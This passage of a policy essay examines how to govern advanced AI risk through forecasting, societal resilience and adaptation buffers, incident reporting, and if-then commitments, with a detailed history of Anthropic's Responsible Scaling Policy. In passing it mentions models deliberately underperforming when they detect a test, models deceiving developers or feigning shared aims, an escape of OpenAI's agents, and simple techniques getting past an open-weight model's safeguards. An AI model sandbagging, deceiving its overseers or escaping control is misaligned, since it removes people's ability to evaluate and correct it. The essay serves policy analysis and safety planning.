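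The starting value of 8 hours is also out of date. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to a working month takes about 2.1 doublings, which is between seven and eight months at the current pace and about 14 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. At either pace, a two-year programme that began today would finish after models had reached the one-month horizon.

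### Asking many people

Where nobody has measured a trend, forecasters can pool judgements. They write a question with a deadline and a clear test of the answer, ask many people for a probability, and combine the replies, often by taking the median. The result is a probability, or a date by which the group thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Forecasters repeat the question as news comes in, and after the deadline they score each person's accuracy. Some projects ask AI researchers, who know the technology, and others ask trained generalists, who can match experts on well-specified questions about the near future.

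Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap probably reflects the phrasing, but the events also differ. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used and when it visibly changes society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Security agencies need the earliest of these dates, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used, while a labour ministry has time to watch the job market.

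Pooling forecasts can also hide disagreement, because the median of two opposed groups may be a view that almost nobody holds. In one tournament on existential risks, experts and trained forecasters debated for months and still disagreed substantially about AI.

Disagreement among forecasters hardly matters for some preparations. If $1 billion of masks and air filters would prevent $50 billion of damage in an epidemic started with AI's help, the purchase pays for itself when the chance of such an epidemic is above 2 per cent. If half of a panel puts the chance at 5 per cent and the other half at 40, the government should buy the masks and filters without waiting for the panel to agree. Precision matters more for expensive measures, where the break-even probability falls within the range of disagreement.

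Sarma and colleagues add that a probability alone often doesn't help officials, who want to know what their own choices would change. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how likely an event is with and without government funding for a given defence.

### Writing a future out in detail

A panel answers one question at a time, but some dangers come from several developments affecting one another. Scenario writers try to identify these dangers by writing out a full sequence of events. The best-known example is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. "AI 2027" starts from the present and moves forward one period at a time, with each period describing what would plausibly follow from the earlier ones. The project drew its inputs from trends and expert opinion, then had to decide how companies and governments would respond to them.

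In the story, Chinese spies steal an American company's best model early in 2027, as AI is beginning to speed up AI research. The theft shrinks the American lead, which makes everyone less willing to slow down later. A trend line for computing power would not show that connection. The scenario is a reason to protect models against theft by foreign states before AI research speeds up, since good security takes a long time to build.

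Detail makes a scenario useful, but it also makes the scenario unlikely to come true as written. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Readers tend to forget this because a vivid story feels likely. "AI 2027" is best used to test plans, and a government could reasonably do so while doubting every date in it.

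One advantage of a detailed scenario is that people can check it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared "AI 2027" with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the tasks AI could complete in the scenario were more than 100 times as long as those in the companies' figures. Office work is messier than benchmark tasks, which probably explains part of the gap and makes the comparison a little unfair to the scenario. But a planner who had relied on "AI 2027" to predict what AI would be doing in ordinary workplaces by now would have been badly misled.

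### Testing today's models

The most direct way to forecast a dangerous ability is to look for early signs of it in existing models. Testers choose a danger, work out which skills it would require, and design tasks that test them. They give the model suitable tools, try to bring out its best performance, and compare its results with those of people. METR runs each of its tasks six times and checks for cheating, which usually takes at least a week or two. Repeating the test on each new model shows whether the ability is growing, and testers may see it grow well before it is good enough to be dangerous.

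One example is the ability to do AI research, which worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on this ability. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. But Faisal reports that one recent model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

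That early sign could prompt companies to start measuring how much of their own research AI now does. Sarma and colleagues want them to record this in a standard format that they could share if needed. They also recognize that a company might withhold its figures because rivals may not share theirs and regulators may take an interest. Outsiders would then have to guess from indirect signs. Tests of AI systems can also miss abilities, so a poor score is weaker evidence than a good one.

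### Planning without a date

Some critics think AI forecasts lack the foundations that make other forecasts trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from a reference class, a large set of similar past events, and a poker player can calculate the odds from an exact model of the game. They argue that AI risk has neither a reference class nor an exact model, so estimates of it are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Forecasters of distant events also get little feedback. Nobody can yet score a forecast about the arrival of human-level AI, whereas a weather forecaster can learn from a mistake the next day.

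The objection is strongest against probabilities of catastrophe and much weaker against forecasts of next year's time horizon, which draw on years of data and can soon be checked. But questions with quick, clean answers tend to be narrow, so forecasters can get reliable feedback mainly on questions that matter less. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which is decided by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95 per cent chance by 2040, but good exam results are weak evidence that AI can replace professionals.

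Convergence Analysis, a research group, accepts much of this criticism and recommends scenario planning. Like RAND's methods for deep uncertainty, scenario planning aims for a strategy that holds up across several futures instead of one. Planners choose the uncertainties that matter most, give each a few possible values, and combine them. One of the group's examples crosses three timelines (business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, or in about five) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. The planners then ask how each proposed policy would fare in all nine resulting futures. They look at combinations because the uncertainties interact. Twenty years may be better than five if safety is hard, but if safety is easy, people might prefer to have the benefits sooner.

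Grids quickly become unmanageable. One study that the group reviews had 14 uncertainties and more than 15 million combinations. Its researchers cut these to four scenarios by surveying experts and looking for clusters in their answers, which reintroduced expert judgement even though scenario planning was supposed to rely on it less. Planners also need judgement when no policy does well in every scenario, because they must then decide which futures are more likely. Convergence Analysis therefore presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting that helps identify which questions are worth forecasting. In the hospital example, nobody needs a forecast to justify repairing the most exposed systems first, but one would help with the harder decision of whether to pay extra to finish the whole programme early.

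Narayanan and Kapoor reject drastic controls on AI and put little trust in estimates of the probability of disaster, but they still call reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal". They would fund research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, because strikingly little is known about it, and require more monitoring of AI's uses and failures. They also want early-warning systems, which they think would help however AI develops. They think governments should judge every AI policy partly by how much it would help people learn about AI. For instance, open-weight models make it easier for outside researchers to study the risks, while keeping a model on its developer's servers may make it easier to see how people use it.

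## The case for adapting: building defences and responding to harm

The case for adapting relies on a forecast few people dispute, that any given AI capability will get cheaper to build and more developers will have it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, which OpenAI had built in 2020. A government can supervise a few large companies, but supervising every small developer, and one day perhaps individual citizens, would be impractical and, Bernardi and colleagues think, undesirable. Safeguards inside the models don't solve this problem, because some developers leave them out and people who have a model's parameters can often remove them cheaply. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that society should also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

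Adaptation has worked for older technologies. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of cars. Road deaths rose with traffic until about 1970, then fell although the number of vehicles kept growing. Manufacturers added seat belts, airbags and crumple zones without making cars slower, governments enforced speed limits, and drink-driving became less acceptable. But cars had been common in some countries for decades before deaths began to fall, and effective measures against smoking also came decades after people widely understood the harm.

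### Three ways to stop a phishing attack

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptations into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. Their phishing example, in which a criminal uses a language model to fool a company's staff, includes all three:

- Avoidance: Hiding employees' contact details is one example. Prosecution is another, even though it comes after a crime, because the prospect of punishment deters other criminals.
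- Defence: Besides training its staff, the company can install software that warns them about suspicious messages, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- Remedy: Planting false documents is not the only option. Suppose the company makes weapons, and the criminal sells its designs to a foreign state. Building the weapon may take know-how that nobody has written down, so the government can give the staff who have it reasons not to work for that state.

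Narayanan and Kapoor also think the best defences against phishing lie outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. Unlike restrictions on writing emails, these would not get in the way of legitimate work. Security specialists developed all of them against human criminals, and they work without any control over the AI that wrote the email.

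Layers of defence are powerful even when each is imperfect, because their effects multiply. Suppose a criminal sends 1,000 emails, a filter lets through 5 per cent, staff fall for 4 per cent of those that arrive, and the approval rule stops half of the resulting attempts. One attempt succeeds. If AI lets the criminal send ten times as many emails and makes each one twice as convincing, 20 attempts succeed. The company could get back to one by letting only 1 per cent through the filter and training staff until they fall for 2 per cent of the new emails. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, but an email good enough to fool the filter may also be more likely to fool its reader.

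Criminals also change their methods, so Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. People identify and assess a risk, then find and compare possible responses, then put the best ones in place and measure how well they work. In the phishing case, a developer might test before release how persuasive a new model's emails are, while companies report the attacks they see. A firm could then compare two kinds of training by sending harmless fake emails to its own staff and counting who clicks. It would adopt the better one and keep counting, because worsening results would be a sign of a new risk.

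Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to carry out this cycle. They expect AI to strain that capacity more than smoking or climate change have, because AI changes faster and its role in a particular harm is often hard to trace. For example, a company that loses its designs to a phishing email may never learn whether a language model wrote it.

### The case against nonproliferation

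In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping dangerous AI away from attackers is a brittle strategy because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but governments could partly enforce it because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are well known and adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months.

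Governments would then have to keep tightening the controls. To keep a capability from criminals permanently, they would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, which would require licences and continuing official control over what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor want supporters of such controls to say where they would stop. They also expect the new powers to be permanent, since AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. They cite the US government's treatment of encryption as a precedent. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed mandatory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

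Narayanan and Kapoor call the most drastic measures "extraordinary" and give three marks for recognising them:

- The measure is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, and it is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative would do.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, for example by forbidding a company to sell a tool that criminals might misuse.
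- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Plan S would have the first two, but might not have the third if legislatures ratified the treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor consider American export controls on chips a modest intervention by comparison, and they think having outsiders test a model before its release could give defenders more time.

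Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that relying on nonproliferation makes the damage greater when it fails. A single breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could put a dangerous capability in many hands at once, and a society that had relied on scarcity would have few other defences. This objection applies mainly to governments that choose nonproliferation instead of resilience. A government that pursued both would be no less prepared when the controls failed, unless the controls had made it complacent or kept good models away from defenders, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

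Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments neglect resilience because it requires so many people to cooperate. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and somebody has to get help to schools, hospitals and small businesses that cannot defend themselves. They think the US federal government is bad at this because it has spent decades accumulating procedures and ways for one body to block another. Restricting AI companies is much easier, since the president can sometimes do it alone, and it has moral appeal because it burdens the companies that create the risk. This explanation also counts against their own strategy, which depends on the kind of policymaking they say the government does badly. They answer that governments need to get better at it anyway, both for AI and for whatever technology comes next.

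### Adaptation buffers

Supporters of steering would reply that AI does have a physical bottleneck, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that this bottleneck is useful for policies with frontier targets but not for those with fixed-capability targets. Frontier targets are whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. These need ever larger computing clusters, so export controls can realistically limit how many countries or companies build them. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack the power grid. That ability gets cheaper every year, and export controls cannot stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement.

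Plan S warns of algorithmic progress that would cut the cost of training a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four, even if chips did not improve. By analogy, Toner imagines a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

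Toner proposes instead to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can build the best models' defensive skills into widely used security software before attackers have equally good models. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, pay for medicines that work against many viruses, and help power and water companies rework their security. Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and means these ideas as a sketch.

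Toner supports some nonproliferation as a way to lengthen the buffer. If developers keep a new model private for a year before anyone publishes an equivalent, defenders get a year to prepare. Forecasting also gives defenders more time, because they can start preparing before a capability arrives. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

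Britain's AI Security Institute measured the buffer for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. The best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The newer open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. On short tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents at advertised prices.

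It is not clear that the gap has kept shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a different measure, from the research group Epoch AI, to a newer open-weight model called GLM-5.3. Either way, defenders have months, which is long enough to repair some urgent flaws but far too short to replace the computer systems of a country's hospitals.

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately created a buffer by giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out sophisticated hacks by itself, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, though finding a flaw does not repair it. About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. Simple techniques got past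 its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in portraying open ones as dangerous, but people who favour open models also think GLM-5.3 crossed the same capability threshold.

One of them is the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). More than a month after the release, he had seen little public evidence of serious new harm, and he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software and an increase in reported hacks followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert still thinks that open-weight models with these abilities speed up existing trouble rather than create a new kind, but he says he is nervous about that view and concedes that "fine" may have been the wrong word. His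 evidence counts against predictions of immediate collapse, but it can't show how much the buffer helped, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the same model in April.

The same release can be tolerable in one place and reckless in another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) builds this into its proposed risk thresholds for open-weight models. It compares a society's resilience, meaning the amount of risk it can safely absorb, with what the model enables, who might misuse it and where people would use it. Better defences could then justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, provided they improve faster than attackers gain access to new capabilities.

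### Reporting, response and recovery

Some attacks and accidents will happen during the buffer or after it, and society can learn from them only if somebody reports them. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, explain in plain words what happened and why it qualifies, and state whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

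Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, writes in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) that the incidents that count include the materialisation of a catastrophic risk and a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A California State Assembly analysis, written before the bill passed, described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

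These definitions are strict. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under them, though it might have to be reported in another category. Near misses are often the most useful incidents for adaptation, because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. A law that mostly collects reports of injuries and disasters will give less warning, and yearly summaries without names will reach other companies late. The state can act sooner on the full reports, which it may share with the governor, the legislature and the federal government.

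Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies, but their 2025 list of resilience policies includes reporting requirements, which do. Reporting costs a company much less than a ban on releasing a model would. Most of the expense of adapting falls on others, including hospitals, schools and local governments, which gain little from selling AI.

Response plans set out who does what once an incident has begun, and recovery measures reduce how long the damage lasts. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the electricity grid after an attack, and schemes to compensate victims. If somebody uses AI to manipulate an election, a government with strong evidence could hold the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after other problems. Toner wants plans for restoring the whole economy after a major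 cyberattack. Most of these preparations would also help after a storm or an ordinary crime, so the money is not wasted if the AI threat is smaller than expected.

Their remedy for a loss of control is less reassuring, because it would work only while government agencies still had the power to use it. If people have handed important decisions to AI systems that decide badly, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that these agencies could remove the systems from their roles, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers.

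### Unforeseen abilities and harm without recovery

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest things he has read about AI. He agrees that AI's economic effects have so far been ordinary, but disagrees about its danger. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his argument, AI models develop abilities that even their developers did not foresee, so AI could quickly become dangerous in many fields at once. Thompson thinks this makes AI abnormal and can justify extraordinary rules, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

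*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that cars and social media also had effects nobody predicted, while some widely predicted harms of AI, such as the manipulation of elections, have not materialised. This only partly answers Thompson's point. The surprises with cars came from how people used them, and manufacturers knew roughly what cars could do, but an AI developer may not know what its own model can do.

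Narayanan and Kapoor give a closer example from computer security. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, and they ended up more secure. The transition to a networked world was still painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

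Unforeseen dangers can also be a reason to adapt, because measures such as backup power and disease monitoring help even when nobody has identified the danger in advance. This is why Wildavsky preferred resilience where prediction was poor. But surprise undermines the adaptation buffer, which exists only if defenders learn of an ability before attackers can use it. Toner acknowledges that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer for that ability.

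Some harms also leave nobody able to recover. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a single case could be enough to cause such harm. It presents engineered pathogens as the most concrete danger because AI would only have to make it easier for a person to design and produce one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can act on these requirements now, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is a reasonable answer because it aims to stop the attack and doesn't depend on recovering from it, but the screening must have few gaps.

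The case for adapting is harder to make for AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question, as better measurements did when astronomers feared that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2032. They expect defences against misuse, such as better cybersecurity, to help against misaligned AI too. The blog post replies that the risk is more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI, which no measurement today can settle. Toner limits her argument to misuse, which people have long experience of handling, and is much less confident that adapting would work against machines more capable than humans. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some damage could become permanent before institutions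 respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor make some allowance for being wrong. They think most of their resilience policies would help whatever happens with AI, but that one group, which includes promoting competition through open-weight models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That would be difficult with open-weight models because, as AISI points out, a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing it.

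## If-then commitments: rules that act when a threshold is reached

Being ready to change course helps little unless someone decides in time that the evidence has changed, and the people who decide are often those with the most to lose by stopping. An if-then commitment is meant to settle the decision in advance. A developer or regulator specifies a dangerous capability and the safeguards it requires. If a model reaches that capability before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses work until they are.

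Supporters can argue that if-then commitments have the merits of all three stances. A commitment can stop a company from building or releasing a model, which is steering. Capability evaluations provide the warning that forecasters try to give, without requiring agreement on when a capability will arrive. The burden also stays small until a dangerous capability is close, which should appeal to people who would rather adapt to actual capabilities than to hypothetical ones. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary commitments would serve as a trial run for regulation, because companies would find out which tests and safeguards were practical before any law required them.

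### One commitment, step by step

Karnofsky works through a single example, the threat of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons and would greatly increase the number of people able to make them.

The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The tripwire describes what somebody could do with the model, so it stays relevant however developers build it. But it is hard to observe, and people can disagree about what counts as "substantial".

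The ideal test would give determined people with no relevant training some basic equipment, a moderate amount of money and the model, and compare their success at making a weapon with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would involve making and releasing weapons. Testers can substitute a harmless microbe, but such trials are slow and expensive. In another method, novices first attempt the tasks while exchanging messages with a human expert, which shows the researchers which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. The researchers then put the novices' questions to a model and see whether it answers as well as the expert did. The cheapest tests, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, are sets of questions about chemistry and biology.

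Any of these tests can mislead. A model might fail a test that it could pass with better prompts or more tools, or it might deliberately underperform because it detects signs of a test. It might also pass because it has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky therefore wants skilled testers to have enough time to find out the most each model can do, and wants safeguards to be required once tests suggest that the tripwire is near, before there is proof that a model has crossed it.

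The safeguards must reliably stop even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. They must also make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's parameters, because anyone who has the parameters can undo the model's training to refuse. To test whether users can get the advice, a company can hire a team to attack its defences and accept the defences only if the team fails.

Finally, a developer that cannot meet both conditions should delay releasing or even storing the model until it meets them. A developer that took this seriously would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appeared, because a finished model has to be stored somewhere.

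An if-then commitment depends on a threshold set far enough ahead of the danger, a test that detects when a model reaches it, and a developer willing to stop. The last condition is the hardest to secure by a voluntary promise, because the promise matters most when the developer has the most to lose by keeping it. Karnofsky recognised that cautious companies might stop while reckless ones rushed ahead. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, releasing a company if a rival that ignored such rules was close to building more capable models. This would make commitments easier to make, but in a close race the clause may apply almost all the time.

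### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. The designs varied. OpenAI's, for example, rated each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

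Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. It described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, expecting to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

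Anthropic reviewed its own compliance a year later, and its published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. More importantly, the first policy called for tests that would give warning while models were still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, but the tests in one field had not been designed to provide this safety margin. Anthropic concluded that nobody yet knew how to predict such a margin with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

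Whether the margin is wide enough for a given testing interval depends on the rate of progress. Suppose effective scale, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows ninefold each year, a figure Anthropic has since used as an illustration. A sixfold increase then takes about ten months, so a company that tests every six months should catch a model inside the margin. If progress became twice as fast, the increase would take about five months, and a model could pass through the whole margin between two tests.

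In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its third-level safeguards, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic took this precaution because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. This is the clearest example of an if-then commitment working as intended, since the company put costly protections in place before anyone had shown that the harm was likely.

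The same month also showed a weakness of voluntary rules. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, narrowed the third-level security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been a sensible one. But a company that writes both the threshold and the safeguard can relax the safeguard just as it becomes required, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment.

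Anthropic (2026) lists several successes in explaining its later rewrite of the policy. Its staff built increasingly accurate classifiers because they had to meet the third-level standard, which proved practical to meet. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies introduced classifiers of their own. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This partly fulfilled the hope that voluntary practice would lead to law, but Anthropic describes these rules as transparency requirements, and legislators adopted the practice of publishing a framework more readily than the promise to stop.

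### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to persuade others. If one of its models became able to help make biological weapons from start to finish, the company would add safeguards and show its evidence to governments and rivals, who might then act too. This mostly didn't happen. Models approached the thresholds, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed them.

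Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and biology is its main example. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a large trial in which people did laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

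The ambiguity arises because most of the tests are easier than making a weapon. They can show clearly that a weak model is below a commitment's threshold, but their results become unclear at about the point where models might be capable enough to cross it.

A company that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has, as Anthropic did in 2025. That is reasonable when the required safeguards are manageable. The same rule is much harder to follow when it would mean halting development for years, and a company that is unsure of its own evidence has a weak case for asking its rivals to halt.

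The threshold for AI research raised a similar difficulty. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for all such models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a new one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

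### Dropping the promise to pause

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include keeping the third-level protections. The industry recommendations contain the stronger measures, including security good enough to stop most governments' hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic no longer promises to take those measures alone, and it removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable.

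Anthropic's main reason is competition. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thinks some of the higher safeguards would be impossible without help. It cites RAND's judgement that nobody can currently achieve security against the best-resourced attackers, and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies. Government action had also been slower than Anthropic had hoped.

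Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, though it would then have to press the US government to act. So in principle, every commitment already depended on what competitors did. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards than the earlier versions did, and Anthropic will strengthen them if other developers strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

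The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious defect in the zone of ambiguity, where the evidence can support either answer and the company has a stake in which one it chooses. Stricter consequences can therefore make the assessment less reliable, unless someone outside the company does it.

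Williams and Freund consider two alternatives for Anthropic. It could have honoured the promise and fallen behind, or left it in place and used the escape clause when the time came. The second option would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and add new measures. But they also describe what was lost. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have meant breaking a public promise, with all the scrutiny that brings. A real pause would have been a believable sign of danger and might have moved governments to act. Publishing a report that the risk is too high, with a justification for going ahead anyway, will not have the same effect.

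People who had relied on the promise were much angrier. Some recalled Anthropic employees comparing the policy to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Others said that people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that a rule is no commitment if its author can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, regretted that the original gave such a strong impression of a promise to act alone, but said that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim of such policies. The escape clause supports his account, but it was in a footnote, while the words "public commitment" were in the opening sentence of version 2.2. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct people who took the promise as binding.

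Some critics want companies to adopt retroactive if-then commitments. A company would ask what it would have promised years ago if it had known what AI would soon do, and then act as if it had made that promise. For example, someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if a model deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims, and models have since shown behaviour of that kind. The proposal is meant to counter people's tendency to move the threshold a little further away as they get used to each new ability. But nobody made the promise in 2020, so people today can imagine whichever one supports their present view. They may also have learned since then that an ability is less dangerous than it sounded. The idea works better when a company moves a threshold it really did set. The company could then be asked to show what it has learned that would have persuaded the people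 who first set the threshold.

### More openness, fewer promises

Version 3.0 introduced two new kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards in use and the reasons for continuing. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that published this in a structured way. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals with dates, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them.

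The Roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting this goal by January 2027, but met it in October 2026. An ambitious goal that engineers think they can reach may well produce more work than a standard nobody expects to meet. Setting goals this way also leaves the company free to choose ones that do not slow it down.

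Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic still largely oversees itself, since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to keep secret. Their analysis predates several changes. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

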